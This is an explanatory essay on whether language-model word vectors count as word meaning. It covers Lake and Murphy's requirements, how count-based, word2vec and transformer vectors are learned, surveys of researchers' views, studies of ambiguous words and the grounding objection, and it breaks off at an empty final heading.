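# Do language models' word vectors count as word meaning? The grounding, intention and instruction objections

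## What it would take for a word vector to be a word's meaning

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It represents each word as a word vector, or embedding, which is a long list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces this practice to the distributional hypothesis, an older idea in linguistics that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Some psychologists have proposed that such vectors are also a fair model of what people have in their heads when they know a word.

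Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, argue against that further step, and a dinner-table example illustrates much of their case. Someone looks at the place settings and remarks that a knife is dirty. To say so, the speaker has to recognize the knife, notice the food on it and find the words for both. A listener who fetches a clean one has understood the remark as a request and worked out what sort of thing "knife" stands for. If the replacement is the wrong kind, the speaker may say they were hoping for a butter knife, and these words come from a desire rather than from something the speaker sees. Then a parent tells the children that forks go on the left and knives on the right, which teaches them something about knives in general and may affect how they lay a table years later. Whatever a person has in mind in knowing the word "knife" has to support describing,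 requesting, following instructions and teaching.

### Three accounts of word meaning

Most philosophers and linguists start from reference, the relation between a word and the things in the world it picks out. In the simplest version, the meaning of "dog" is the set of all dogs, and people use the word correctly when they apply it to members of that set. Lake and Murphy point out that this set keeps changing, because thousands of dogs are born and die every day. Today's set probably has no member in common with the set of thirty years ago, yet the meaning of "dog" has not changed. Formal linguists therefore treat the meaning as more like a function that takes a possible world and a time and returns the dogs that exist there and then. This covers long-dead dogs, dogs in novels, and the dogs in a sentence about what dogs would chase if there were no cats.

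Linguists accept this machinery because it connects words to things in the world. Telling someone to look for blueberries on the other side of the hill is useful only if the words lead them to blueberries. But nobody can hold infinitely many sets of dogs in their head, so the function cannot be what a speaker knows when they know the word "dog".

The logician Gottlob Frege had already distinguished a word's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, and a person can understand both phrases without realizing that they name the same planet. Frege took senses to be public, shared by everyone who speaks the language. Many psychologists have since treated them as private mental descriptions. On this view, a speaker knows that dogs have four legs and fur, bark, and weigh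 somewhere between 5 and 75 pounds. This description is short enough to remember and lets the speaker recognize most dogs on sight.

Lake and Murphy hold that a word is a pointer into a person's concepts, a view they describe as the predominant one in psychology. Concepts are the building blocks of what someone knows about the world, and hearing a word gives access to the relevant part of that knowledge. In their example, Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to a reception because of Fred, then explains that Fred is her dog. Todd now understands because the word "dog" gives him access to what he knows about feeding, walks and how badly dogs take to being left alone, though Marjorie has mentioned none of this. Concepts also connect to the world through perception and movement, which is why a person who hears "Watch out for the car" can find the car and jump back onto the sidewalk. Words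 can also change a person's concepts. A child who calls a goat a cow, and hears the word "goat" in reply, may form a new concept because of the correction. Lake and Murphy decline to draw a line between word meaning and general knowledge, and their argument does not require one.

These accounts set different standards for a word vector. If meaning is reference, something has to link the numbers for "knife" to actual knives. If meaning is sense, understood as a mental description, the numbers have to contain enough information to tell a knife from a spoon. On the pointer account, the vector has to give access to a whole body of knowledge, and that knowledge has to connect with seeing, wanting and doing. Lake and Murphy hold the models to this last standard.

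### The thesis and the five requirements

They consider the claim that a model's vectors work in the same way as whatever people acquire when they learn a word, so their thesis is narrower than "language models don't understand". They mostly set aside the stronger claim that people also learn words the way models do, which they find less plausible. They conclude that the systems are "fairly successful models of human word similarity" but fall short in many other respects. The vectors, they write, are too strongly linked to patterns in text and "too weakly linked to the desires, goals, and beliefs" that people use words to express. They argue that word meanings must also be grounded in perception and action, and must combine flexibly. They therefore deny that text-based systems alone could be the basis of a psychological theory of word meaning. They do not predict that such systems will fail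 at useful tasks, and they note that past predictions of that kind have a mixed record.

An older theory shows why similarity isn't enough. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate words on scales such as from fast to slow and from happy to sad. They found that the ratings often reduced to three dimensions: how good, how strong and how active a thing seems. Words with similar scores behaved alike in certain experiments. But Lake and Murphy observe that someone could know a word's three scores precisely and still not know whether it was a noun or a verb. They grant that modern vectors, which have hundreds of dimensions or more, hold far more information than Osgood's scales, but they doubt whether it is the kind of information that lets anyone use the word.

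To make "use the word" definite, they list five things that word representations must support. The examples are theirs.

1. Describing a scene in front of one, or understanding such a description: "The orangutan is using a makeshift umbrella."
2. Choosing words on the basis of one's own desires, goals or plans: "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter."
3. Responding appropriately to instructions and requests: "Pick up the knife carefully."
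4. Producing and understanding new combinations of words: "apartment dog."
5. Changing one's beliefs about the world because of what someone says: "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals."

Lake and Murphy offer these five conditions as a minimum. A model that failed even one would fall far short of talking and understanding as people do, and meeting all five might still not be enough.

The grounding objection comes from the requirement about describing scenes, and is that a text-trained vector has no tie to what its word is about. The intention objection comes from the requirement about desires and goals. The objection is that people speak because they want to get something across, while a text predictor has no such desire behind its words. The instruction objection comes from the requirement about requests, and is that understanding "pick up the knife" involves knowing what to do about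 a knife. The requirements about combining words and revising beliefs are somewhat different, because Lake and Murphy chose them to illustrate how language draws on knowledge and adds to it, and could test both with text alone.

The models they tested date from before 2021. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion adjustable parameters, up from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. It arrived too late for their experiments, so they judged it from its developers' paper. They expected it to do better than GPT-2 at combining words. They saw no real advance on the other requirements, because GPT-3 had learned from text alone, its objective was to predict the next word whatever the task, and it had no new mechanism for forming or changing beliefs.

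These are mostly judgments about how GPT-3 was built, and some are stronger than others. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that a model only predicts words because it learned by predicting the next word. This inference treats the training task as a full description of the system. It also leaves out post-training, when developers use example conversations and human rankings of a model's answers to turn a text predictor into something like ChatGPT. The criticism weakens the argument about goals more than the one about perception. Millière and Buckner think it plausible that a model's training data limit what it can represent, and we can reasonably ask whether text contains enough about knives before anyone runs the model. It is much harder to tell from how a model was trained whether anything in it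 functions as a goal.

### What the requirements do not demand

Lake and Murphy say that a program without eyes or hands could still meet the requirements about scenes and instructions. It need not interact with the world, but it needs representations of objects, properties, relations and categories that "could describe the world if appropriate interfaces were provided". This seems right, since a paralyzed person who cannot pick up a knife still understands a request to do so.

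The concession rules out a superficial version of the objection, but it makes the serious version harder to test. Lake and Murphy suggest that attaching a camera or a robot arm is one way to check that a model's representations can make contact with the world. But engineers might attach a camera and then train the whole system further on captioned pictures, as happened with the captioning systems Lake and Murphy discuss. If the system then described scenes well, the word vectors might already have had the necessary content, or they might have gained it from the pictures. A cleaner experiment would leave the language model unchanged and train only a simple connection between it and the camera. Success would be some evidence that text had already supplied part of the necessary content.

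### A theory of people, or a fact about machines?

Lake and Murphy ask whether these vectors are a good psychological theory of human word meaning. Philosophers more often ask whether the words a model produces mean anything at all. People often confuse the two questions, but the answer to either one could be yes while the answer to the other is no.

Lake and Murphy themselves describe one such case, an old-fashioned airline booking program. It turns a request for a morning flight from New York to Miami into a formal description, matches it against real schedules and perhaps sells a ticket. Because its words connect to actual flights, they allow that it may count as a semantic system in a theoretical sense. But it fails as a theory of human word meaning. Such programs typically answer in canned phrases, have no information about what an airplane looks like, and cannot learn a new fact about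 air travel from a customer who mentions one.

The opposite case would be a model whose vectors matched human concepts closely but whose sentences meant nothing. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have the right kinds. A closer fit between vectors and human similarity ratings would not affect either premise.

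Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five standard positions. They differ over whether chatbots trained on human feedback have something that plain language models lack, and over which kind of meaning is at stake. Inferential meaning concerns a word's connections to other words and thoughts, such as the step from "it's a knife" to "it has a blade". Referential meaning concerns a word's connection to things in the world, such as actual knives. Those who think models have it disagree about whether its source lies inside or outside the model. Someone could consistently accept that a model's words have inferential meaning and deny that they have referential meaning. Millière and Buckner think much of the dispute comes from unstated assumptions about what meaning is, because these assumptions determine which evidence people count as relevant.

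### What researchers have believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. Each had co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". For a multimodal model, one that also learns from images or other non-text data, 67% agreed, so a fair number of respondents evidently thought that perception made the difference. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding.

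The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. The even split therefore reflects disagreement about the word as well as about models. It also depends partly on who replied. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of respondents but only about 35% of the members of the field's professional association.

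*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer survey, with 303 complete responses collected between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. Asked which of a list of abilities current systems lack, only about a third ticked understanding, which Højer and colleagues call a change since 2022. Opinion probably has changed, but the two results are only loosely comparable. The earlier question was about what a text-only model could ever do, while the later one was about existing systems. Respondents who left a box unticked also did not necessarily believe that systems have that ability, since 47% did not tick embodiment even though ChatGPT plainly has no body. Only 29% were prepared to call the systems intelligent.

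Philosophers are more doubtful than computer scientists, at least about the related question of whether language models know things. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports a survey in which 54% of philosophers said that language models do not currently know things and 11% said that they do. Among computer scientists, 31% said that models do not and 34% said that they do. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes.

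Writers on the subject still disagree. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators in a debate about linguistics and language models, says it is hard to maintain that the leading models "do not understand language at all", and cites their mastery of ordinary usage. It sides with the commentator Lupyan, whose *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) includes a small experiment in which people rated sentences by GPT-5 about as meaningful as sentences by other people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that result and keep their conclusion, because the ratings measure how meaningful readers found the sentences, while their argument is about whether the model had the intentions that literal meaning requires.

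## How word vectors are learned from text and what they record

All word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist J. R. Firth put in 1957 as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Words can be related in two ways under this hypothesis. In an example from *Semantic memory* (Kumar, 2020), "ostrich" and "egg" may be related because they often occur together, while "ostrich" and "emu" may be related because they occur with similar other words, whether or not they occur together. Much of the argument over what word vectors record is about which of these relations a method captures.

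### Counting

The oldest method starts with a table of counts. Suppose that in some small collection of text the words "knife", "spoon" and "dog" occur next to "cut", "eat" and "bark" this often:

| | cut | eat | bark |
|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| spoon | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Each row is a word vector of three numbers. The cosine similarity of two words is the sum of the column-by-column products of their rows, divided by the product of the rows' lengths. (A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squares.) For "knife" and "spoon", the products add up to 8 × 2 + 4 × 9 + 0 × 0 = 52, the lengths are about 8.94 and 9.22, and the cosine is 52 / 82.5 = 0.63. "Knife" and "dog" overlap only in the column for "eat", and their cosine is 12 / 84.9 = 0.14. By this measure, "knife" is much more similar to "spoon" than to "dog", although the table has no label for cutlery.

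The table also leaves out whether "knife" and "spoon" ever occurred side by side. *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective* (Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli, 2019) illustrates this with another toy table, in which "physician" and "doctor" never occur together. Both occur with "patient", "hospital" and "medicine", and the cosine of their vectors is 0.995. In real text, synonyms also rarely occur close to each other.

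Common words dominate raw counts. "Dog" occurs near "the" far more often than near "bark", but this carries no information about dogs. The usual remedy is to compare each count with the count we would expect by chance. In the toy table, "eat" accounts for 16 of the 35 occurrences and "knife" for 12, so if the two were independent we would expect them together 12 × 16 / 35 = 5.5 times. They occur together only 4 times, whereas "knife" and "cut" occur together 8 times against an expected 3.4. Dividing every count by its expected value lowers the cosine of "knife" and "dog" from 0.14 to 0.05, because the overlap at "eat" now counts for less, and leaves the cosine of "knife" and "spoon" at 0.60. Many models use the logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information.

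Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), which Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais published in 1997, added a step that compresses the table. Its columns were documents rather than neighbouring words, and its text came to 4.6 million words. Such a table is very large and mostly empty. LSA compresses it with singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that best reconstruct all the rows and discards the rest. Each word ends up with a few hundred numbers instead of many thousands.

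Compressing the toy table's original counts from three numbers per word to two raises the cosine of "knife" and "spoon" from 0.63 to 0.96, while "knife" and "dog" end up at 0.11. The discarded direction is mostly the contrast between cutting and eating, which had separated knives from spoons. A real model keeps hundreds of directions and loses far less, but some words still come out as similar because compression has dropped part of what distinguishes them. Even so, Günther and Landauer both credit compression with large gains in performance, and LSA did well enough on part of the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, to earn a passing grade.

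### Predicting a missing word

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues published Continuous Bag-of-Words (CBOW), a method that learns word vectors by guessing missing words. It belongs to the word2vec family of models. Lake and Murphy illustrate the task with the sentence "Chris bit into the juicy ___ and placed it on the kitchen counter", where "plum" or "orange" would be a sensible guess.

CBOW begins with arbitrary numbers for every word. For each gap it averages the vectors of the surrounding words and then scores every word in its vocabulary by how well that word's vector matches the average:

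$$\text{sim}(w, C) = w \cdot \left( \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i} c_i \right)$$

Here *w* is the vector of a candidate word, *C* is the set of surrounding words, |*C*| is how many there are, and the *c*'s are their vectors. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, as in the cosine but without dividing by the lengths. A second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

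$$P(w \mid C) = \frac{e^{\text{sim}(w, C)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\text{sim}(w', C)}}$$

The sum at the bottom runs over every word in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the vocabulary held only "plum", "knife" and "idea", and their scores were 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The training procedure then adjusts all the vectors slightly to make the word that actually filled the gap more probable next time. "Plum" and "orange" fill many of the same gaps, so their vectors move closer together over billions of adjustments.

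Counting and predicting are more similar than they seem. Günther and colleagues cite Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, who showed mathematically that word2vec in effect compresses a table of pointwise mutual information without building the table. The practical difference is that word2vec learns from one passage at a time, while LSA needs all its text at once.

Both methods lose word order. Lake and Murphy observe that adding up the word vectors in a sentence gives the same result for "The angry dog bit a sleeping snake" and "A sleeping dog bit the angry snake". Both methods also give "bank" a single vector, whether the text is about rivers or money.

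### Changing the vector to suit the sentence

The transformer, the design behind all the leading language models, deals with both problems. It starts with a fixed input vector for each word, much like a CBOW vector, and adds information about the word's position. (Large models work with pieces of words, but this doesn't matter here.) It then revises every vector based on the others.

Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, explains the main step, self-attention. For the sentence "She swims toward the bank," the model computes three new vectors from each word's vector, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the query for "bank" with each word's key to get a score for that word, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The model then adds the value vectors in those proportions to produce a new vector for "bank". If "swims" receives a large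 share, its value vector contributes heavily to the result.

A transformer performs this attention step many times in parallel, with separate sets of queries, keys and values, and combines the results. It then passes them through another network and repeats the process in the next layer. The smaller version of Google's 2018 model BERT has 12 of these parallel mechanisms in each of its 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96 in each of its 96 layers. Training alone determines what each mechanism responds to. BERT learned by filling gaps in text, and its vector for "bank" draws on words on both sides. GPT models learn by predicting the next word, so their vector for "bank" can reflect only the context before it.

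In a transformer, "the word's vector" could mean the input vector or any of the contextual vectors in later layers. Researchers who want a single vector to compare with people have to construct one. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), for instance, averages a word's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences from the web, which produces something closer to the old kind of word vector. Lake and Murphy used the input vectors for words in isolation and the top layer's contextual vectors for words in sentences.

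### The neighbours of "dog"

In most of these models no single number in a vector stands for having fur or being able to bark. Researchers therefore often inspect a vector indirectly, by listing the words whose vectors lie closest to it. Lake and Murphy took a published list for LSA and made their own for three later models:

| Model | Nearest neighbours of "dog", closest first |
|---|---|
| LSA | barked, dogs, wagging, collie, leash, barking, lassie, kennel, wag |
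| CBOW | dogs, puppy, pup, canine, pet, doggie, beagle, dachshund, cat |
| BERT | dogs, cat, horse, animal, canine, pig, puppy, bulldog, hound |
| GPT-2 | dogs, Dog, canine, Dogs, puppy, cat, animal, pet, horse, pup, puppies |

LSA's list mixes kinds of dog with things dogs do and things people buy for them. LSA also places "horse" closer to "saddle" (cosine 0.91) than to "horses" (0.83). It places "compute" closer to "valuation" and "inventory" than to "computed" (0.35), although "compute" and "computed" differ only in tense.

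The later models do much better. Their closest words to "dog" are all animals or other words for dogs, and their closest word to "horse" is "horses". But "pig" should not be as close to "dog" as "bulldog" is, and "saddle" is still closer to "horse" than "mule" is in CBOW and than "zebra" is in BERT. Lake and Murphy conclude that the models are roughly right but get the details wrong.

Some of the improvement probably comes from more text rather than a better method. The CBOW model in the table was trained on 630 billion words. Another CBOW model, trained on film subtitles, produced a list for "elephant" that was as mixed as LSA's. The choice of context probably matters too. "Dog" and "kennel" appear in the same articles, so a method that counts words per document will tend to give them similar vectors, even though one word can seldom replace the other in a sentence.

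### Association is not similarity

Lake and Murphy object to LSA's list because it does not distinguish similarity from association. Things are similar when they share properties, like dogs and wolves, and associated when they tend to go together, like dogs and leashes. One of them admits to mixing up SUVs and minivans, but says people usually understand him anyway. If he mixed up "SUV" and "wheel", they would conclude that he did not know what one of the words meant, even though every SUV has wheels.

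The distinction between similarity and association affects how much we can infer from psychological experiments. In a priming experiment, people respond faster to a word when a related word comes just before it. Because word vectors successfully predict this effect, some psychologists have concluded that the vectors explain something about meaning. But priming depends heavily on association. A review that pooled many such experiments found that similarity without association speeds people up only about half as much as association does. "Cat" goes with "meow", "tuna", "whiskers" and "bowl", and a person could learn all these pairings without learning what a cat is. In Lake and Murphy's view, using a single cosine to predict both similarity and association conflates two different things.

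This is a good objection to using one cosine as a measure of meaning, but a weaker one to the vectors themselves, because a vector can hold information that its cosine with another vector does not show. Lake and Murphy acknowledge that a separate program can sometimes learn to pick out particular relations from the vectors, such as that of a category to its members, but they argue that needing such a program shows that LSA and similar models do not represent similarity adequately on their own. Günther and colleagues view the same kind of result more favourably, arguing that if a simple procedure can recover the relation, the information must already have been in the vectors. The strength of this argument depends on the procedure, because one that learns from thousands of labelled examples may be supplying some of the knowledge itself.

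### The "bank" test

To see whether a sentence changes a word's vector in the right way, Lake and Murphy gave BERT three sentences containing "bank". They compared its top-layer vector in each with those of four other words in the neutral sentence "She sees the ___":

| Other word | She sees the bank. | She swims toward the bank. | She deposits it at the bank. |
|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
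| ATM | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| shore | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| beach | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

When the sentence gave no clue to the meaning, BERT's vector for "bank" was closer to the money sense. It moved toward "shore" when the sentence mentioned swimming and back toward "ATM" when it mentioned depositing something. GPT-2's vector behaved similarly. BERT's vector for "lead" also shifted correctly, toward "metal" when someone lifted the lead and toward "win" when someone scored and took the lead. GPT-2's vector stayed closer to the sporting sense throughout.

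Lake and Murphy consider this a promising result on an easy test. The vector moves toward the right meaning, but someone who understands that a woman has lifted some lead also knows that lead is heavy, soft, poisonous to swallow and good at blocking radiation. A cosine of 0.59 with "metal" does not show whether the vector records any of these properties, and a fair test would have to check for each one separately.

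### Do readers supply the meaning?

Lake and Murphy also suggest that researchers who look at a list of neighbours and feel that the model has grasped the word may be giving it credit for their own knowledge. They show one of LSA's lists without its target word: "sculptured", "sculptor", "sculpture", "Acropolis", "colonnade", "Athena", "Parthenon", "gymnasiums". Most readers can work out that the missing word, which is "statue", has to do with ancient Greek art. They can do this because they know that the Parthenon is a temple and know what people used to put in temples, whereas the model has only the closeness of the vectors.

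They make a similar point about plurals. "Knife" and "knives" occur in the same kinds of passages, so their vectors are close, but this pattern alone doesn't require the model to represent that one word refers to a single thing and the other to several.

This seems right as a warning about evidence. A list that makes sense to a reader shows that the vectors preserve some regularity in how people write, but the reader supplies the interpretation. The charge applies only where a person has to interpret the output, though. If a model's vectors predict how similar people will judge two words to be, or if changing a vector changes what the model does next, the result doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. The case for vectors has to rest on evidence of this kind, and there is a fair amount of it.

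### The case for vectors as a theory of the mind

Günther and colleagues searched the 1,000 most cited articles that cite the original LSA paper for misleading accounts of vector models. One common claim is that the models are engineering tools and not theories of the mind. They answer that the models imply a theory of how people learn, in which people acquire word meanings by picking up regularities in their experience of how words are used. Other research has shown that people are good at learning regularities, in language and elsewhere. Psychologists have shown that the word2vec procedure is mathematically equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of how animals and people learn which events predict others.

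The models' predictions are fairly accurate. The best models' predictions correlate at around 0.8 with people's ratings of word similarity, about as well as people agree with one another. Günther and colleagues do not infer from this that the theory is true. They say that a theory is psychological because of the subject it covers, and that experiments must determine separately how good it is.

They also defend the single vector against the complaint that it blurs a word's senses together. The vector for "mouse" is an average over all uses of the word, but in their plot its 50 nearest neighbours form separate groups for the computer device, the animal and the laboratory animal. Context can bring out one group or another. In a model by the psychologist Walter Kintsch, the vector for "shark" in "My lawyer is a shark" shifts toward nearby words that also suit "lawyer", and ends up closer to "viciousness"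 than to "fish".

Their defence does not answer Lake and Murphy's main complaint. Ratings, priming and synonym tests only relate words to other words, while people also use words to talk about what they see and want. On perception, Günther and colleagues reply that text contains a surprising amount of information about the physical world. They also say that the distributional hypothesis does not limit "context" to text, and that researchers have relied on text mainly because it is plentiful and easy to divide into units. Other models already combine text with images and sounds. The second reply preserves the general theory by giving up the restriction to text, but Lake and Murphy's thesis was about systems that learn from text alone.

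The defenders also acknowledge problems with vector models. Most of these models represent an average speaker rather than any particular person, and one study suggests that they fit only highly literate people. Different models solve different problems, but as of 2019 none solved them all.

### Standing meaning and context

The models in that defence mostly had one vector per word. Transformers give each word a fixed vector and then a contextual one, and Grindrod asks what theory of meaning this arrangement would amount to. Philosophers disagree about how far a word's meaning depends on the occasion of use. "The Netherlands is flat" seems true in a conversation about countries and false in one about snooker tables. Radical contextualists hold that a word's standing meaning, the part that stays the same from one use to the next, is never itself part of what a speaker says. Semantic minimalists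 hold that standing meanings are complete enough to give every sentence a literal content.

Grindrod argues that transformers fall between minimalism and contextualism. The input vector acts as a standing meaning and is the same kind of object as the contextual vector, a list of the same length. This fits minimalism, but self-attention almost always changes the input vector, as contextualists would expect. The shared length is weak evidence that the two vectors hold the same kind of meaning, since the network's design more or less requires it. Better evidence comes from other researchers, who replaced a transformer's input vectors with word2vec vectors and lost no accuracy at sorting documents.

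Linguists usually distinguish homonyms such as "bank", whose meanings are unrelated, from polysemous words such as "book", which can mean a physical object or the work it contains. A transformer gives both kinds of word a single input vector and then uses the surrounding sentence to distinguish their meanings. In BERT, the neighbours of "rock" include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff" along with "pop" and "punk", so the vector lies somewhere between the word's geological and musical senses. Grindrod finds this counterintuitive for homonyms, since it is natural to suppose that they have two separate entries in the mind. However, the vector may also encode the fact that the word is ambiguous. Researchers have trained a classifier that detects ambiguity quite accurately from single vectors of the older kind.

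This shows that the old objection to vectors, that one list of numbers cannot serve for every use of a word, no longer applies to the models people use. It cannot show that transformers understand words, because Grindrod assumes from the start that they interpret sentences successfully and asks how they do it.

### Word senses in more recent models

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through every layer of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used pairs of sentences, such as one about a cat chasing a mouse and one about the batteries in a wireless mouse. At each layer they measured the distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two vectors for the shared word. In Qwen the typical distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late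 ones. The other two models showed the same rise and partial fall. But the models' next-word predictions for the two sentences differed most in the late layers, where the vectors had moved closer together again.

The researchers then took the vector for a word from one sentence and put it into the other. This had little effect in the early layers, but in the late layers about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence that supplied the vector. Some effect was inevitable, since a model predicts the next word from the vector of the word before it. But the experiment shows that two vectors can have a fairly high cosine and still lead to very different behaviour. Lake and Murphy's "bank" and "lead" tests relied on top-layer cosines, so the measure may partly explain GPT-2's failure with "lead".

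Scott and colleagues' distances also need careful interpretation. One of their sentences begins "The bank of the river", and in models that take in only earlier words, the vector for "bank" cannot yet reflect the river. Part of the distance must therefore come from how the sentences open rather than the word's sense. As a check, they compared words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances. But those pairs contain the same words, so a better comparison would be two quite different sentences that use "bank" in the same sense.

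Researchers disagree about where in a model a word's senses separate most clearly. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper layers and the attention mechanism help to tell a word's meanings apart. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 in which information about word meaning peaked early, around layers 6 to 8 of 32. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that had to name a word's sense from its vector in Google's Gemma-12B did worst in the middle layers, where Scott and colleagues found the senses furthest apart in their models. These studies used different tests as well as different models. A classifier that chooses among the 1,000 most common senses of all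 words can often be right by recognizing the word and guessing its usual sense, but recognizing the word doesn't help when the test measures the distance between two uses of the same word.

Current tools for inspecting models also have trouble separating a word's senses. A sparse autoencoder is a program that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each meant to stand for one thing. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), between 18% and 32% of the active features in each layer of GPT-2 fail to separate different senses of the same word, and an autoencoder with four times as many features does no better.

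When asked which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses, models now usually choose correctly. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, gave six open models sentences that each contained one of 20 ambiguous words, such as "bank", "crane" or "spring", along with a list of the word's main senses. When the models explained their reasoning first, they chose correctly 92.7% of the time on average, and the best model reached 97.0%. All six models date from late 2023 to early 2025, so today's leading models would probably do better.

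The same models did worse when they had to judge, without a list of senses, whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They averaged 78.5% on these 20 words and 66.8% on a harder set with finer distinctions. But when people reviewed 140 of the errors on the harder set, they judged that the model had been right in 76 cases and had mistaken the word's sense in only 19. On the easier set the models made more real mistakes, and they also tended to split senses too finely. One model treated a sports club and a club with a governing committee as different meanings, while the human label counted both as an organized group. This looks more like disagreement about where one meaning stops and the next begins, which dictionaries also disagree about, than ignorance of the word. Lake and Murphy could still point out that when the models did have a list, its senses were described in words, so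 a model that chose correctly had matched one piece of text with another.

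## The grounding objection: words that are not tied to perception

A model that picks the right sense of "bank" from a list has matched some words with other words. According to the grounding objection, such matching can never be enough for meaning, because at some point words have to connect to things that are not words. The objection is older than word vectors. Three thought experiments have shaped it, and because they start from different premises, a good answer to one may not answer the others.

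### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room argument against the view that a computer would understand Chinese if nobody could tell its written replies from those of a Chinese speaker. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the computer's work by hand. He would take in Chinese characters, follow rules based only on their shapes, and hand back other characters. He argued that a person could carry out every step of the program without understanding Chinese, and that a computer running the same program has nothing relevant that this person lacks, so the computer does not understand Chinese either. Critics often reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and paper. Searle answered that someone who memorized the rules would be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese.

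Searle's argument is about running a program, whatever the program learned from. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, considers learning. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each unknown string of characters leads to more unknown strings, and looking them up never reveals what any of them means. An adult who already speaks another language might just manage it by relying on that language and on experience of the world, as people who decipher ancient languages do. Harnad thinks it impossible for a learner with no first language, which is roughly the position of a computer that has only symbols. His argument assumes that definitions link symbols only to other symbols, and that a symbol means something to its user only if the chain of definitions ends in something other than a symbol. He calls the question of how the chain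 could end that way the symbol grounding problem. Until someone solves it for a given machine, the machine's symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning only because people read them.

Harnad was arguing against programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed them as part of the solution. In his sketch, a network would learn to distinguish horses from other animals by reliable features of the shapes they cast on the retina, and the word "horse" would name whatever has those features. Someone who had learned "horse" and "stripes" this way could then learn from words alone that a zebra looks like a striped horse. Today's language models are neural networks, so Harnad's 1990 argument applies to them only in part. A network trained only on text has the kind of learning mechanism he recommended, but it lacks the sensory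 input.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed their version of the grounding objection directly at language models. They distinguish form, any observable piece of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, the relation between forms and something outside language. For them, that something is what a speaker intends to communicate, which raises a separate objection. They claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much training data it receives.

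In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how one islander, B, will answer the other, A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often used to say. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails at this point.

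The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction now looks wrong. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current chatbot would offer sensible advice, though most have also learned from pictures and human feedback, so they are not quite in the octopus's position. Bender and Koller argued that because people always have new things to say, an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorize, but language models produce suitable answers to requests nobody has made before.

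Bender and Koller also give a thought experiment that does not depend on a model talking nonsense. Someone trains a system on English text and a huge pile of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures, then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that the test is ridiculously unfair, but say that this is the point, because a person who knows English can answer such questions and the system's training data lacks the information it would need to do so. The argument depends on whether that information really is missing, which reflection alone can't settle.

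### Where the vector for "knife" leads

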